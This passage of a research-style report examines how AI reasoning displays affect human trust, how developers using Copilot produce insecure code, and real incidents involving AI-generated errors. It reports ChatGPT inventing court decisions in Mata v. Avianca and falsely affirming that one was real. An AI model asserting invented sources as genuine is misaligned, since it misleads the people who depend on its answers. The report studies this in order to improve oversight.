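#### Short and long versions of the same reasoning

A larger experiment varied how much reasoning people saw. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people decide which job candidates to hire, with recommendations from Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group saw no reasoning, another saw one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and the last saw three lines of reasoning that all led to it. The reasoning shown was a condensed version of the model's trace, similar to the summaries that many chat apps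 display.

In the first 20 rounds, participants and the model had the same information about each candidate. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating of the candidate's personality, and the researchers told them that the model did not have this rating. The table shows how often participants' final decisions agreed with the model.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
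| Participant knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |

Seeing the reasoning made people about four percentage points more likely to agree with the model when they knew something important that it did not. The amount of reasoning made no clear difference. But longer explanations raised people's confidence in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, perhaps because it measured confidence as a probability, which can show smaller changes than a yes-or-no decision.

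The personality rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. Chen, Gao and Liang take the smaller gains as evidence that displayed reasoning crowds out people's own knowledge. But they also report that seeing the reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first 20 rounds. Higher initial accuracy makes the later gain smaller, so misplaced trust may not explain all of the difference.

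#### Contradictions and doubts

A trace might also help readers by exposing the model's mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched people answer questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT was wrong in 13 instances, and in 9 of those the person's final answer agreed with it. Its text sometimes contained a contradiction, as when it first gave 2008 as the year Tesla introduced its first car and later gave 2006. According to Palod and colleagues, the study found that such inconsistencies and links to sources both made people less likely to rely on wrong answers.

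Long traces could have the same effect because they contain many changes of mind. But *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read flawed reasoning about moral judgments, and their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether the reasoning was sound.

These experiments show what happens when people see more or less of a model's reasoning. None of them changed how long the model reasoned before it answered, which an app's designer can control separately.

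### Programmers who use AI assistants

Early experiments with programmers used models that are now obsolete. The best known, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), had 47 participants, mostly students, of whom 33 could use OpenAI's Codex model. One task was to write a function that opens a file but refuses any path outside a given folder. Participants with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often than those without it on four of the five tasks analysed, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

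Other early results were less negative. An experiment with 58 students found that Codex increased critical security bugs by at most 10%. Another, with 25 students and professionals, found that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot improved security on a complex problem but not on a simpler one.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes both of these experiments and adds a newer one with 44 professional developers. Each developer completed one task with Copilot and another without any AI tool. One task was to write code that opens an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to use OAuth, a system that lets an application read someone's Gmail account without having their password. For each task, 22 people used Copilot and 22 did not. The researchers told participants they would check the code for security.

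| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth: working programs | 10 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| OAuth: average time | 62 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Connection: working programs | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Connection: average time | 26 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Connection: old or unspecified protocol version | 19 | 18 |
| Connection: accepts any certificate | 2 | 1 |
| Connection: no check of the server's name | 22 | 22 |

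No program was fully secure, with or without Copilot. On the OAuth task, Copilot therefore doubled the number of working but insecure programs from 10 to 20, while the insecure share of working programs stayed at 100%. "Fully secure" is a strict standard because one missing check is enough to fail it. Since every program failed, this measure could not have detected a small improvement in security.

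Only seven developers mentioned security in their prompts, and five of those had copied the words from the task description. One of the other two asked Copilot to review the finished code for security, received sensible advice, and stopped without following it. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert. The code in Copilot's first answer still accepted any certificate, but Copilot corrected this when the developer asked it to check again.

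To see how much such a request helps, Mousavi and colleagues added one to the end of 38 saved conversations. Copilot then corrected the protocol version in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing check of the server's name in 42%. The model could often write the safer version but had not done so without being asked. This supports the argument that models do not always use the security knowledge they have. It does not show that longer reasoning would have had the same effect, because the request told the model what to look for.

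Many participants did not recognize that their code was insecure. General distrust of AI does not seem to prevent this. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), most of the 14 developers rated their trust in AI between 4 and 7 out of 10 and said that its code needed checking. But none mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two noticed security problems that the task description had not pointed out.

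The Copilot experiment used GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, and the experiment by Perry and colleagues took place before reasoning models existed. Both experiments show that people often accept insecure code, but they don't show whether longer reasoning makes this more or less likely.

Developers using an assistant at higher reasoning effort could deliver less secure code even if tests of the model's code alone show an improvement. Suppose that 40% of an assistant's programs are insecure at low effort and 35% at high effort. If developers catch half of the insecure programs at low effort, 20 per 100 programs get through. If the longer reasoning reassures them and they catch only a quarter at high effort, about 26 get through. Researchers could test this by randomly giving developers an assistant at low or high effort and attacking the code they deliver.

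### Cases from real use

Flaws in AI-written code reach real projects. Mousavi and colleagues cite a study of GitHub code snippets that developers had produced with Copilot and two other assistants. About 30% of the snippets had security weaknesses, of 43 different kinds. This doesn't show that AI made the projects less secure, because a person might have written the same flaws.

The US National Vulnerability Database entry CVE-2025-48757 concerns Lovable, a service that builds websites from plain-language descriptions. Some of the generated sites lacked proper rules about which database records a visitor could see, so strangers could read or change the data. Such rules are a typical example of a requirement that users leave unstated. Semafor reported in May 2025 that researchers had found exposed data in 170 of 1,645 sites. Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that customers are responsible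 for protecting their own data.

In the best-known case of false citations, *Mata v. Avianca* in New York, two lawyers submitted a brief that relied on court decisions invented by ChatGPT. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, it said yes. In June 2023, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. OpenAI did not release o1 until the following year, so long reasoning cannot have caused these errors.

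In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government. The report, which cost about A$440,000, cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used GPT-4o in the work but did not attribute the errors to the model.

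A smaller error occurred in a copyright case that music publishers brought against Anthropic. Anthropic's lawyers explained in May 2025 that they had used Claude to format a citation of a real article. Claude returned the correct link but the wrong title and authors, and a manual check missed the mistake. Claude could already reason at length by then, but it is unclear from the lawyers' explanation whether it did so here.

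| Case | Model | Reasoning setting | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable websites | Not stated | Not stated | Not published |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | ChatGPT, version not stated | No long reasoning available | None |
| Deloitte report | GPT-4o | Not a reasoning model | None |
| Anthropic's citation | Claude, version not stated | Not stated | Not published |

All four cases show harm or a risk of harm outside the laboratory, but none can show that long reasoning caused it. In *Mata*, the model invented convincing sources without long reasoning, and GPT-4o may have done the same in the Deloitte case. More recent cases are therefore evidence against reasoning models only if the records identify the model. A rise in the number of cases would not be conclusive either, because more people now use AI and more judges and editors look for its mistakes.

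### What an incident record would need

To find out whether reasoning contributed to an incident, an investigator would need to run the model again under the same conditions. The record would have to contain:

- The exact model version, including any other model that the service used as a fallback.
- The effort setting or token budget, and the number of reasoning tokens the model used.
- The complete input, including hidden instructions, earlier messages, files and search results.
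- The full reasoning trace, if the developer can provide it, and the final output.
- Every change that a person made afterwards, and any checks they carried out.

The last item matters because a person may have introduced the flaw. A software project's version history can show who added a line, but often not whether an assistant suggested it.

The trace alone would not settle the cause, because the model might have made the same mistake without it. The investigator would therefore need to run the same input many times at each effort level. Suppose that the flaw appears in 30 of 100 runs at high effort and 10 of 100 at low effort. The share of high-effort failures that low effort would have prevented is then at least

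(0.30 − 0.10) / 0.30 ≈ 67%

The two rates are estimates, so this figure is uncertain too. If the flaw appeared equally often at both levels, the runs would provide no evidence that high effort caused it. The developer also has to keep the old model available, because a newer version may behave differently.

Even a perfect record of one incident would not show how often reasoning causes harm, because that also depends on how many tasks went well. If a company recorded 40 security incidents in 8,000 high-effort tasks and 10 in 1,000 low-effort tasks, high effort would have four times as many incidents but half the incident rate (0.5% versus 1%). Developers also tend to choose high effort for harder tasks, which can distort even a comparison of rates. A company could avoid both problems by randomly assigning effort levels to a sample of requests and checking the same number of outputs from each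 level for flaws.
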